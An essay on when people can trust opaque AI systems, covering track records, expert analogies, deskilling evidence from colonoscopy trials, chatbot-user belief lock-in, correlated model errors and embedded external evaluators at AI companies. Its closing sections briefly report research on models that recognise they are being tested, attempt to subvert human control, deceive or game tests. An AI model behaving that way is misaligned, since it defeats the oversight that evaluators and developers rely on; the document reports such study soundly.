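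Ortmann's reply to Koskinen is persuasive. Ortmann keeps her idea that someone must deserve trust, but argues that this can be the people who tested the system instead of people who understand it. A scientist can betray colleagues by faking a test, so relying on those tests still involves trust in the full moral sense.

Duede could also accept most of this, since he thinks opacity is harmless when scientists can verify the outputs. They would still disagree about proteins that no laboratory has measured, for which predictions are most useful. The record applies to such a protein only if it resembles the measured ones closely enough, and biologists can often judge this from what they know about proteins, without understanding AlphaFold2. For example, a good record on proteins that settle into one stable shape is weak evidence about proteins that keep changing shape. Knowledge of the subject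 can thus partly replace knowledge of the model, but only in subjects that people already understand fairly well.

### Are human experts any less opaque?

Defenders of opaque AI often point out that people already defer to experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, calls an expert's reasoning "a genuine 'black box'" for most of society. People know that carbon monoxide can kill them but don't understand why. A doctor could fully explain her reasoning to a patient only by putting the patient through something like medical school, yet it is reasonable and ethical to defer to her. Ross thinks people demand transparency from AI mainly as a sign that it is trustworthy, so they could sometimes do without transparency if they could establish trustworthiness another way.

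Ross also recognizes that opacity can hide discrimination. A hiring model might combine applicants' zip codes and colleges in a way that effectively judges them by race, even if its developers removed race from the data. The more opaque the model, the harder this is to rule out. A model that does this might still have a very good record of picking productive employees.

In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, Boisseau (2026) denies that human experts and AI systems deserve the same blind trust from non-experts merely because both are opaque to some degree. In a talk at the Collège de France, Boisseau also complained that people "unscrupulously" present high-performance systems as capable of making decisions and issuing diagnoses.

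In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They think Boisseau's objections fail, and suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede, by contrast, thinks that the usual grounds for trusting instruments and experts both fail for deep learning.

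Majszak and Sartori's clarification makes the analogy between AI systems and human experts easier to defend, because a source can be an authority, in the sense of being much better placed than its user, without having everything that makes a human an expert. But Boisseau is right that opacity cannot be a reason to trust an expert or an AI system, since a sealed box that tosses a coin is also opaque. The comparison with experts shows at most that opacity does not rule out authority, and a user still needs some reason to think that a particular system has it.

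With human experts, that reason often comes from other experts. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patient but much less so to another doctor, who can read her notes and ask why she ruled out a diagnosis. This difference between human experts and AI systems is real but easy to exaggerate. Koskinen acknowledges that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to themselves, and that scientific communities cope by requiring them to document their work so that others can check it. Colleagues examine the notes, data and results rather than the researcher's brain. People can examine an AI system's arguments and results in the same way, if the system supplies arguments or if somebody can find out whether the results were right.

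Wood proposes comparing opaque AI with a working dog instead, at least at first and in high-stakes work such as medicine and war. The person in charge is then a handler rather than a user, and is clearly responsible for what happens. The comparison fits professionals who train with one system and see its results. It fits Anna poorly, because she seldom learns whether the chatbot was right, and the company may replace the model behind it without telling her.

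### When there is nothing to measure against

Ortmann's reply works for AlphaFold2 because laboratories can measure proteins. Many AI systems answer questions that nobody can check with a comparable measurement. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* discusses one example, programs that detect misinformation. To know that a process for selecting examples of misinformation is reliable, computer scientists have to know that the selected items are misinformation, but they may have no way to establish that except through the process itself.

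An opaque AI system's scores are easy to misread. Suppose human reviewers label statements as true or false, and the system agrees with 95% of their labels. If the reviewers are right 90% of the time, the system's real accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%, depending on how many of the labels it disagrees with are wrong. A developer who chose the system with the highest score would choose one that copied all the reviewers' mistakes, which would score 100%, over one that was always right, which would score 90%.

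Better labels would fix this where reviewers can get them, for example by tracing a false quotation to its source or waiting for an official vote count. Making the test larger would not help, because the same reviewers would supply the extra labels. For statements that nobody can settle with such checks, the score measures only how well the program agrees with the reviewers.

Duede's objection therefore stands in these cases. Durán's indicators can still show that a program is well built and does what its developers intended, but not that its verdicts are true. Ross's comparison with experts does not solve the problem either, since on what Nguyen calls cognitive islands, outsiders cannot tell which human experts are good. Majszak and Sartori's claim that AI can be an authority does not depend on any test, so it cannot help anyone decide which systems are authorities.

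Many subjects mix questions that can be checked with questions that can't, which makes it easy to trust a good record too far. A laboratory can measure how much salt is in a can of soup, so Anna's chatbot could earn a solid record on questions like that. Whether she should give up a food she loves for a small chance of living longer depends partly on what makes a life good, which no laboratory can test. If the chatbot answers both questions in the same confident tone, she may trust its second answer because of a record it earned on questions like the first.

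## Is an AI's authority harder to correct than a human expert's?

A doctor could also earn Anna's trust with good answers about salt and then advise her badly on how to live. Lange thinks misplaced trust is harder to undo when the authority is an AI system. He criticizes "AI preemptionism", the view that the output of a recognized AI authority should replace its user's own reasons. He argues that three objections to preemption by human authorities are each stronger when the authority is an AI.

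One objection is that an authority may overlook something a layperson knows. Patients usually realize this about their doctors, but Lange expects people who know of an AI system's excellent record to assume it has already considered whatever they could add.

Lange also takes up Lackey's objection that preemption keeps people loyal to bad authorities. People can sometimes catch a human expert in a contradiction or notice a bias. But he argues that an AI system can shape what its users see without their knowledge, and that it gives few signs when it fails.

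Finally, people who defer to a source give up their own reasons for a belief. A human expert can usually explain enough to replace some of those reasons, but many AI systems return only a result. If a doctor adopts such a system's diagnosis and stops thinking about the case, nobody in the room has any reasoning that can be checked for errors.

Lange argues for these claims philosophically and reports no experiments, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

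### Can an AI system be an authority at all?

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that an AI can be an authority. As Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald observed that people already defer to things that have no beliefs and give no testimony. He therefore defines an authority as anything that indicates the truth of a claim so strongly that a person should believe it. Bell objects that this definition reduces authority to reliability, since it would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age.

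In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine deny that AI systems have expertise, because an expert must understand a field and exercise intellectual abilities that these systems lack. The University of Zurich's bioethics institute (IBME), in *New Publication*, summarizes them as allowing AI only "weak authority in certain contexts". Ferrario, Facchini and Termine think a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own work can form a hybrid agent with it that can be both an expert and an authority.

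The choice between these definitions matters little to Anna, who believes her chatbot as she would a doctor and faces the same risks whichever definition is used. The idea of a hybrid is more useful because it includes a human who understands the subject and might notice a mistake. This safeguard works only as long as the human keeps the skill to notice mistakes.

Bell recommends reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human adviser, unless a difference between them affects the question. Several differences could affect how easily people can correct an AI system.

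### Choosing what users see

Suppose Anna asks her chatbot for the research on a supplement. Of 20 clinical trials, 5 found a benefit and 15 did not, but the chatbot wrongly tells her that the supplement works and cites three of the favorable trials. She looks them up and finds that all three are real and that the chatbot described them accurately. Three trials drawn at random from the 20 would all be favorable less than 1% of the time, so Anna is likely to think she has strong independent evidence, although she has seen only what the chatbot selected.

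A biased doctor could give Anna the same three trials, but she sees her doctor twice a year. The chatbot may select most of what she reads about food, including anything she reads to check the chatbot.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that people see online, provide the closest evidence on how much such selection matters. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) cites randomized trials, observational studies and simulations in which these systems created echo chambers. It also cites studies with opposing results and notes that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion. Lange's worry about invisible selection is therefore plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

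### Outcomes that nobody observes

A system's decisions can also prevent people from learning that it was wrong. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen 1,000 loan applicants. The model approves 600, of whom 570 repay, so the bank sees a success rate of 95%. The bank refuses the other 400, so nobody finds out whether they would have repaid.

If only 40 of those 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, the model made the right decision for 93% of all applicants, but if 300 would have repaid, it was right for only 67%. The bank's records would be the same in both cases, so the next model trained on them can't learn from them whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

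Human loan officers have the same blind spot, but they do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 20% of good borrowers, and their errors are unrelated. Only about one good borrower in 3,000 would be refused by all five. The others would get a loan somewhere and show by repaying it that any refusals were wrong. If all five banks used the same model with the same 20% error rate, one good borrower in five would be refused by every bank.

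A refused loan applicant cannot prove the model wrong by repaying, but a bank can recover some of the missing evidence by lending to a few refused applicants chosen at random. In breast cancer screening, some errors come to light without such an experiment, because a cancer that a mammogram misses may cause symptoms before the patient's next screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial that counted these cases. Among nearly 106,000 participants, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76).

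### Answers that become the answer key

People test an AI system by scoring it against ground truth, the set of correct answers. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) defines ground truth as information known to be true from objective, empirical evidence. In practice, it often consists of labels that experts have assigned.

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021), an earlier field study, followed managers at a major American hospital as they evaluated five machine-learning tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts. When the hospital tried them, none met expectations, and the managers began to question how certain the experts' labels had been.

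The labels in that study came from people, so the tools had not influenced their own scores. A tool could influence its score if the experts consulted it while labeling. Suppose a system gives the right yes-or-no answer on 80% of scans, and radiologists who have not seen its answers label 95% correctly, with errors unrelated to the system's. The system will agree with 77% of their labels. Suppose a worse system is right on only 60% of scans, but the radiologists see its answers first, adopt them for a random half of the scans, and label the rest as before. It will agree with 79.5% of the labels and appear to be the better system.

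An AI's mistakes can mislead even careful radiologists. Sánchez describes experiments in which people read mammograms much less accurately when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer.

Chatbots can influence their own evaluation in a similar way. Developers train them partly on which answers people prefer. Qiu and colleagues point out that developers treat these preferences as independent evidence of what is good, although people may have acquired them from earlier chatbots. AI systems also write some of the articles and reference works that later systems learn from and users consult for confirmation. A human expert can influence textbooks too, but seldom so many texts on so many subjects.

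### Losing the skill to check

An expert who relies on a system may gradually lose the ability to notice its errors, which Lange calls expertise atrophy. The most discussed evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues on colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025) summarizes the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

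In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors then used it in some procedures but not in others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

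The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed. The later group included more men, but this cannot explain the drop, because men are more likely to have adenomas. More seriously, Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the result "a contested first signal". It points out that the average number of adenomas found per procedure and the number of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which it finds hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This argument is weak for the average number, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about 20% is proportionally almost as large as the main result, and the study may have been too small to confirm it. The argument is stronger for advanced adenomas, whose numbers hardly changed, though the study could not rule out a drop of almost half.

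A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
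|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance after losing it was significantly different from before they got it. Three of the experienced doctors got better and three got worse. A moderate loss is still possible, since the margin of error for this group extends to a fall from 28% to about 23%.

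Pedersen and colleagues note that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software when the final phase began, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it in other procedures. Any loss of skill may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would reassure a hospital whose software breaks down, but would be less reassuring to one that relies on doctors to supervise the software, because they have to catch its mistakes while they are using it.

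Budzyń and colleagues also raise the possibility that doctors' loss of skill could make the software look better. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of procedures with the software. That is less than two percentage points above the 28.4% they found before it was introduced, but the gain looks like more than seven points when compared with the 22.4% they found without it afterward. Zhou thinks this effect is difficult to establish without examining how each earlier trial was designed. If it does happen, a hospital's records will make the software look more valuable because its doctors have come to depend on it.

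Experiments outside medicine provide better evidence that AI caused the change. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading comprehension. AI help improved their performance at first, but after the researchers removed it, their performance dropped sharply and they gave up more easily. According to the paper, this may not hold for every task. The experiments were also short, so they do not show what happens to a skill that somebody has practiced for 28 years.

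Lange thinks experts can avoid atrophy by continuing to reason for themselves alongside the system, and two other experiments offer some support. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with AI help and then without it. Their later skill depended less on how often they asked for help than on how much independent reasoning they kept doing. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that learners who more often asked an assistant for complete answers tended to do worse on a later test. Feedback encouraging learners to think about how they used the assistant appeared to reduce such requests. In both studies people chose how much to rely on the AI, so those already struggling may have relied on it more.

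### When chatbots and users learn from each other

Anna's chatbot influences her beliefs, which in turn influence the next version of the chatbot if its developer trains it on her conversations. This could lead to what Qiu and colleagues call lock-in, where a set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade away.

In their mathematical model, every user wants to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every user makes a new measurement with random error. The chatbot combines the users' current estimates and reports the result. Each user then combines the report with their own measurements, treating it as independent evidence even though their earlier estimate helped to produce it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, as Anna did with the chatbot's answers about eggs.

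Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight the chatbot gives each user's estimate, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will fail to reach the true value whenever

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

The left side is the factor by which confidence is multiplied on each round trip between the users and the chatbot. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25, so the confidence passed back and forth shrinks and new measurements lead everyone to the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the factor is 4, so confidence quadruples on each trip, while the evidence from measurements grows only by a constant amount per round. The group soon becomes so sure of its early estimate that new measurements no longer affect it.

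This result is less alarming than it first appears, because the group may miss the true value only slightly. If 100 users start with unrelated errors, the average of their first measurements alone will typically be about ten times as accurate as one user's. The more serious danger is that the group can no longer learn, which would matter if the early evidence was misleading or the facts later changed. The theorem also assumes that users never discount the chatbot's report to account for their own opinions in it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking would work against lock-in, as would abilities that AI systems acquire from sources other than people.

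They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people held opinions on contested topics from an internet forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority" that they believed was an expert but that only summarized their own opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. Since language models played all the parts, this result may partly reflect how such models respond to an instruction to trust an authority.

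Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through one website over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the website switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

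Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Less varied messages also don't show that users hold false beliefs. People may have learned what the chatbot was good for and stopped asking it about other things.

### Hesitation and written reasoning

Lange writes that AI authorities show no hesitation, self-doubt or accessible reasoning. This is true of a program that returns only a risk score, but no longer of chatbots, which often express uncertainty and write out their reasoning.

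A chatbot's expressions of doubt help users only if its doubtful answers are wrong more often than its other answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 88% of the time and expresses doubt about a fifth of its answers. If it is right on 60% of the doubtful answers and 95% of the others, Anna can save much effort by asking her cousin only about the doubtful ones. If it expresses doubt at random, it will be right 88% of the time whether it sounds sure or not, and its expressions of doubt may only make her trust it more. She would need to check some of its answers independently to find out which kind of chatbot she has.

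When a chatbot writes out its reasoning, Anna can show the argument to her cousin, which weakens Lange's claim that users give up their reasons and receive none in return. But the argument doesn't fully show how the chatbot produced the answer. A model can pick up an answer from a phrase in the question and then write a plausible derivation of it, and it can carry out steps that never appear in the text. If the cousin finds the argument sound, she has a good reason to believe this answer, but she has learned less about how the chatbot will handle the next question.

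People also explain their decisions with reasons they thought of afterward, so this difference between AI and human experts is one of degree. Lange's objection now applies mainly to systems that give results without reasoning and to users who cannot judge the reasoning they receive. In Park and colleagues' experiment, most readers did not notice when an AI's argument lacked an important step.

### Where AI is easier to correct

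Some errors are much easier to find in an AI system than in a person. A bank that suspects that its lending model penalizes certain neighborhoods can give it 10,000 applications, resubmit them with only the addresses changed, and count how many decisions change. It cannot run the same test on a loan officer, because he would remember the applications. A tester can also ask a chatbot the same medical question in a hundred different wordings, which no doctor would agree to.

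Testers can also compare two versions of a system without checking every answer. Suppose an old and a new version both answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 300 of them. The tester needs the correct answers only to those 300 to find out which version is more accurate, because on the rest the two are either both right or both wrong. This comparison doesn't reveal the errors that both versions make. If the new version is worse, the developer can restore the old one, which is not possible with a doctor.

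When a developer does correct an error, the correction can reach every user at once, whereas retraining thousands of doctors who share a mistaken belief takes years. But a new error can spread just as quickly, and Sánchez notes that an AI system's accuracy can drift unnoticed when the patients it serves change.

These advantages help people who have many test cases and their correct answers. Anna has neither, and repeating a question will not expose a mistake that her chatbot makes every time. An AI's authority is therefore often harder for an individual user to correct than a human expert's, but it can be easier for a well-equipped tester.

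### Lange's remedy

Lange applies the total evidence view to AI systems. On his version, users should normally defer, but they should withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
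- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He adds that this is a reason, independent of morality or politics, to keep humans in charge, because somebody has to notice when one of these conditions holds.

People who weigh an AI's output against their own reasons can lose much of its accuracy. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside their own reasoning scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Raz's track record argument predicts this result for people who hold out against a better judge. This is only one trial, and access to a chatbot does not ensure that physicians ask it the right questions, but it suggests that Lange's safeguard could greatly reduce accuracy where a system is very good.

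Lange's rule is also closer to preemption than he implies. Constantin and Grundmann already let laypeople use evidence that an authority seems to have missed, which is nearly the same as his fourth condition. If none of his conditions applies, Lange's user defers, just as Constantin and Grundmann's layperson does. The rule's protection therefore depends mostly on whether users can tell when the conditions hold.

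Doctors can sometimes tell from a system's documentation that a question is outside its domain. Pedersen and colleagues warn that the software in their trial may miss abnormal tissue in patients with inflammatory bowel disease, because the developer's training images may not have covered it. About 13% of their patients had such a disease. A doctor who knew about this possible gap could be more careful with those patients, but would see no warning on the screen. This condition is harder to apply to a chatbot that answers questions on almost every subject in the same way, since Anna doesn't know which subjects anybody has tested it on.

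Users who cannot check answers independently are the least likely to notice recurring errors. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students who never saw the correct answers relied on an always-wrong chatbot about as much as on a perfect one. Professional training may not prevent such mistakes either. Sánchez cites a trial in which erroneous AI advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works. Clinicians may notice when an output plainly contradicts what they see at the bedside but miss a gradual decline in accuracy across thousands of patients.

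Disagreement between authorities is easier to notice, because Anna only has to ask somebody else. She then has to judge whether the other source is comparably reliable, and she may conclude from the first source's long record of apparent success that nobody is. Asking a second source also helps only if it makes different mistakes. If a second chatbot shares four-fifths of the first one's errors, comparing their answers will expose only one error in five. Bell suggests that people can choose between AI systems much as they choose between human experts, by looking at their records, their biases and whether others agree. But agreement deserves less weight when the systems have learned from the same texts.

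Anna can best judge whether she has evidence the chatbot lacks when that evidence is private. She knows that she never mentioned her kidney disease, and Lange suggests that users give the system such information and ask again. But if she has assumed that the chatbot takes everything into account, it may not occur to her to mention it. She cannot tell whether the chatbot has already considered public evidence, such as a newspaper article about salt. If she asks, she has to rely on its reply. If it then changes its answer, it may have recognized a good point or may merely be agreeing with her.

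So it can seem to Anna that none of the conditions hold, whether her chatbot is good or bad. She would then follow Lange's rule by deferring, and her trust would be as entrenched as before.

Lange can answer that the rule applies only to a system that has already qualified as an authority. To qualify, it must at least have shown sustained accuracy in its domain, undergo continuing reliability checks, and give users some way to detect when one of the four conditions arises. He thinks few current systems will easily meet this standard, although some medical imaging tools come close after rigorous clinical validation. Unless someone has checked Anna's chatbot in these ways, Lange's account gives her no reason to defer to it, however good its answers have seemed.

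## Who can check a system on behalf of users who cannot?

Lange's standard requires continuing reliability checks. Anna can do a few of these herself by looking up a sample of the chatbot's answers or asking another source the same questions. For anything more, she has to rely on outside auditors who have access to the system. These methods find different kinds of error.

### Checking a sample of answers

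Suppose the chatbot is wrong on a share *p* of questions, and Anna checks *n* of its answers, chosen at random. Her chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same arithmetic that gives the bound on unseen failure rates. The rarer the errors, the more answers she has to check for a 95% chance of finding one:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers to check |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
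| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

At one check a week, 29 checks would take Anna about seven months, and 299 would take nearly six years. The company would probably replace the model several times in six years, and her checks on an old version would be weaker evidence about the new one.

Anna would not learn much from finding a single error in 29 checks. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time has a 95% chance of making at least one error in that many answers, but a chatbot that is wrong only 1% of the time still has a 25% chance. She should count the errors instead, because the worse chatbot would make at least three errors more than half the time, and the better one only about 0.3% of the time.

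The sample also has to be random, but people tend to check whatever is easy to check. Suppose 60% of Anna's questions concern things like the salt in a can of soup, and the chatbot gets 2% of these wrong. The rest concern the long-term effects of diet, and it gets 25% of those wrong, which makes its overall error rate about one in nine. If she could check 29 answers drawn at random from all her questions, she would have a 97% chance of finding an error. If all 29 are about things like soup, her chance is only 44%.

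Users could share the work of checking. If 299 people each checked one random answer and pooled the results, they would learn as much as one person who checked 299. But they would have to report the correct answers as well as the mistakes, because otherwise nobody could tell whether 20 errors came from 200 answers or 200,000.

None of this matters much for a single decision. If Anna is about to combine two medicines on the chatbot's advice, she should ask a pharmacist, because that check can protect her from a dangerous error even if she learns almost nothing about the chatbot's overall reliability.

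### When nobody has the right answer

Anna cannot look up an answer that nobody knows. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a test for such cases, which looks at how far a model's recommendation survives changes to the question. One of their examples is whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. The test has four steps:

- The tester asks the same question ten more times.
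- The tester changes the wording but not the decision, for instance by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
- The tester narrows the question, for instance to engineering students.
- The tester broadens it or moves to a related case, such as high school students.

A recommendation gets the lowest rating, No Warrant, if the model changes it at either of the first two steps. It gets Conditional Warrant if the model first changes it when the question narrows, and Basic Warrant if the model changes it only when the question broadens. A recommendation that never changes gets Strong Warrant.

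Vardi and Sedoc compared the ratings with the judgment of experts who had already sorted 40 questions into the four categories. For all six models tested, the average rating rose or stayed level from each category to the next, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. On another 100 questions about everyday and professional choices, those with higher ratings tended to have more agreement among the roughly 21 people who answered each one. The ratings also contained information that the model's stated confidence did not.

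Agreement among people is only indirect evidence, since people can agree on a wrong answer, as most students did about the canoe. Vardi and Sedoc state that warrant is distinct from correctness, and a model that makes the same mistake every time can earn the top rating. Suppose Anna asks whether salt or a potassium-based substitute is better for an adult with high blood pressure. A good chatbot recommends the substitute but reverses itself if the adult also has a kidney disorder that makes potassium dangerous. Its recommendation gets Conditional Warrant, and Anna learns from the reversal when the advice stops applying. A chatbot that recommends the substitute to everyone would pass that step and could end up with a higher rating than the good one.

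The test is also strict, because one reversal is enough to lower the rating. The first two steps involve about 14 questions. If a sound recommendation had a 2% chance of flipping by accident on each question, it would get No Warrant about a quarter of the time. Vardi and Sedoc record the number of reversals at each step along with the rating, so a user can see whether there was one reversal or seven.

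### A second opinion from another system

The more errors two chatbots share, the less useful one is as a check on the other. Suppose Anna puts yes-or-no questions to two chatbots that are each wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. They agree on 82%, and those shared answers are right 98.8% of the time. If both are instead wrong on 6% of questions, their shared answers are right only 93.5% of the time.

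| Both wrong | They agree | Right when they agree | Share of the first chatbot's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 6% | 92% | 93.5% | 40% |
| 9% | 98% | 90.8% | 10% |

The more errors two chatbots share, the more often they agree, so two that nearly always agree may be poor checks on each other. Anna cannot tell from the rate of agreement alone whether their errors are shared. Two excellent chatbots, each wrong on 4% of questions and with independent errors, would also agree about 92% of the time, and their shared answers would be right 99.8% of the time. Somebody has to score both chatbots against known correct answers to distinguish the two cases.

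*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

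*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure of similarity that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable. When models graded other models' answers, they favored models similar to themselves. Anna should therefore give less weight to a second chatbot's approval of the first one's answer, especially if the two are closely related.

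Neither result can go directly into the table above. The 60% figure concerns which wrong answer two models chose, not how often both were wrong, and newer models have since overtaken those in both papers. But if the trend in these papers has continued, a second chatbot is a weaker check today than it was in 2025.

A less accurate source can be a better second opinion if it makes different mistakes. Suppose Anna asks a dietitian who is wrong 15% of the time, with errors unrelated to the chatbot's. When the dietitian and the chatbot agree, they are right about 98% of the time. The two chatbots that are both wrong on 6% of questions are right 93.5% of the time when they agree. The dietitian and the chatbot will disagree on 22% of questions, and the chatbot is still right on 61% of those, so a disagreement gives Anna a reason to look further rather than side with the dietitian.

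### Letting auditors inside

A user who compares answers learns nothing about how a company trained its model or what the company's own tests found. Even specialists miss a lot if they can test only the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons: a model may cause harm inside the company long before its release, safety depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, and models may recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees.

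On October 15, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

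OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organizations. Besides METR and Apollo Research, they are Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. Each has its own assignment:

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would detect it |
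| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the monitoring of models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game a test |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes more limited access, which it says is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further request. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and can request redactions of any non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. However, it takes no payment and may disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions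 affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it is essential that it have the right to explain the limits of its own work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes other terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, including that OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. However, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

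### What METR could and could not publish

METR had already spent the late summer and autumn inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic had written that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how METR compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that describing the figure as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

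Outsiders could not have noticed this difference by testing Claude, because it was between two versions of a document, only one of which was public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

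An auditor can also find bad reasoning behind a correct conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk discussed in the report was very low, but only because other evidence had appeared in the meantime.

The autumn study was harder for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The benchmark scores alone gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of them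 gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR therefore relied on further evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster.

METR could list what was redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not publish it. A reader who wonders why METR chose two rather than 1.4 has to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

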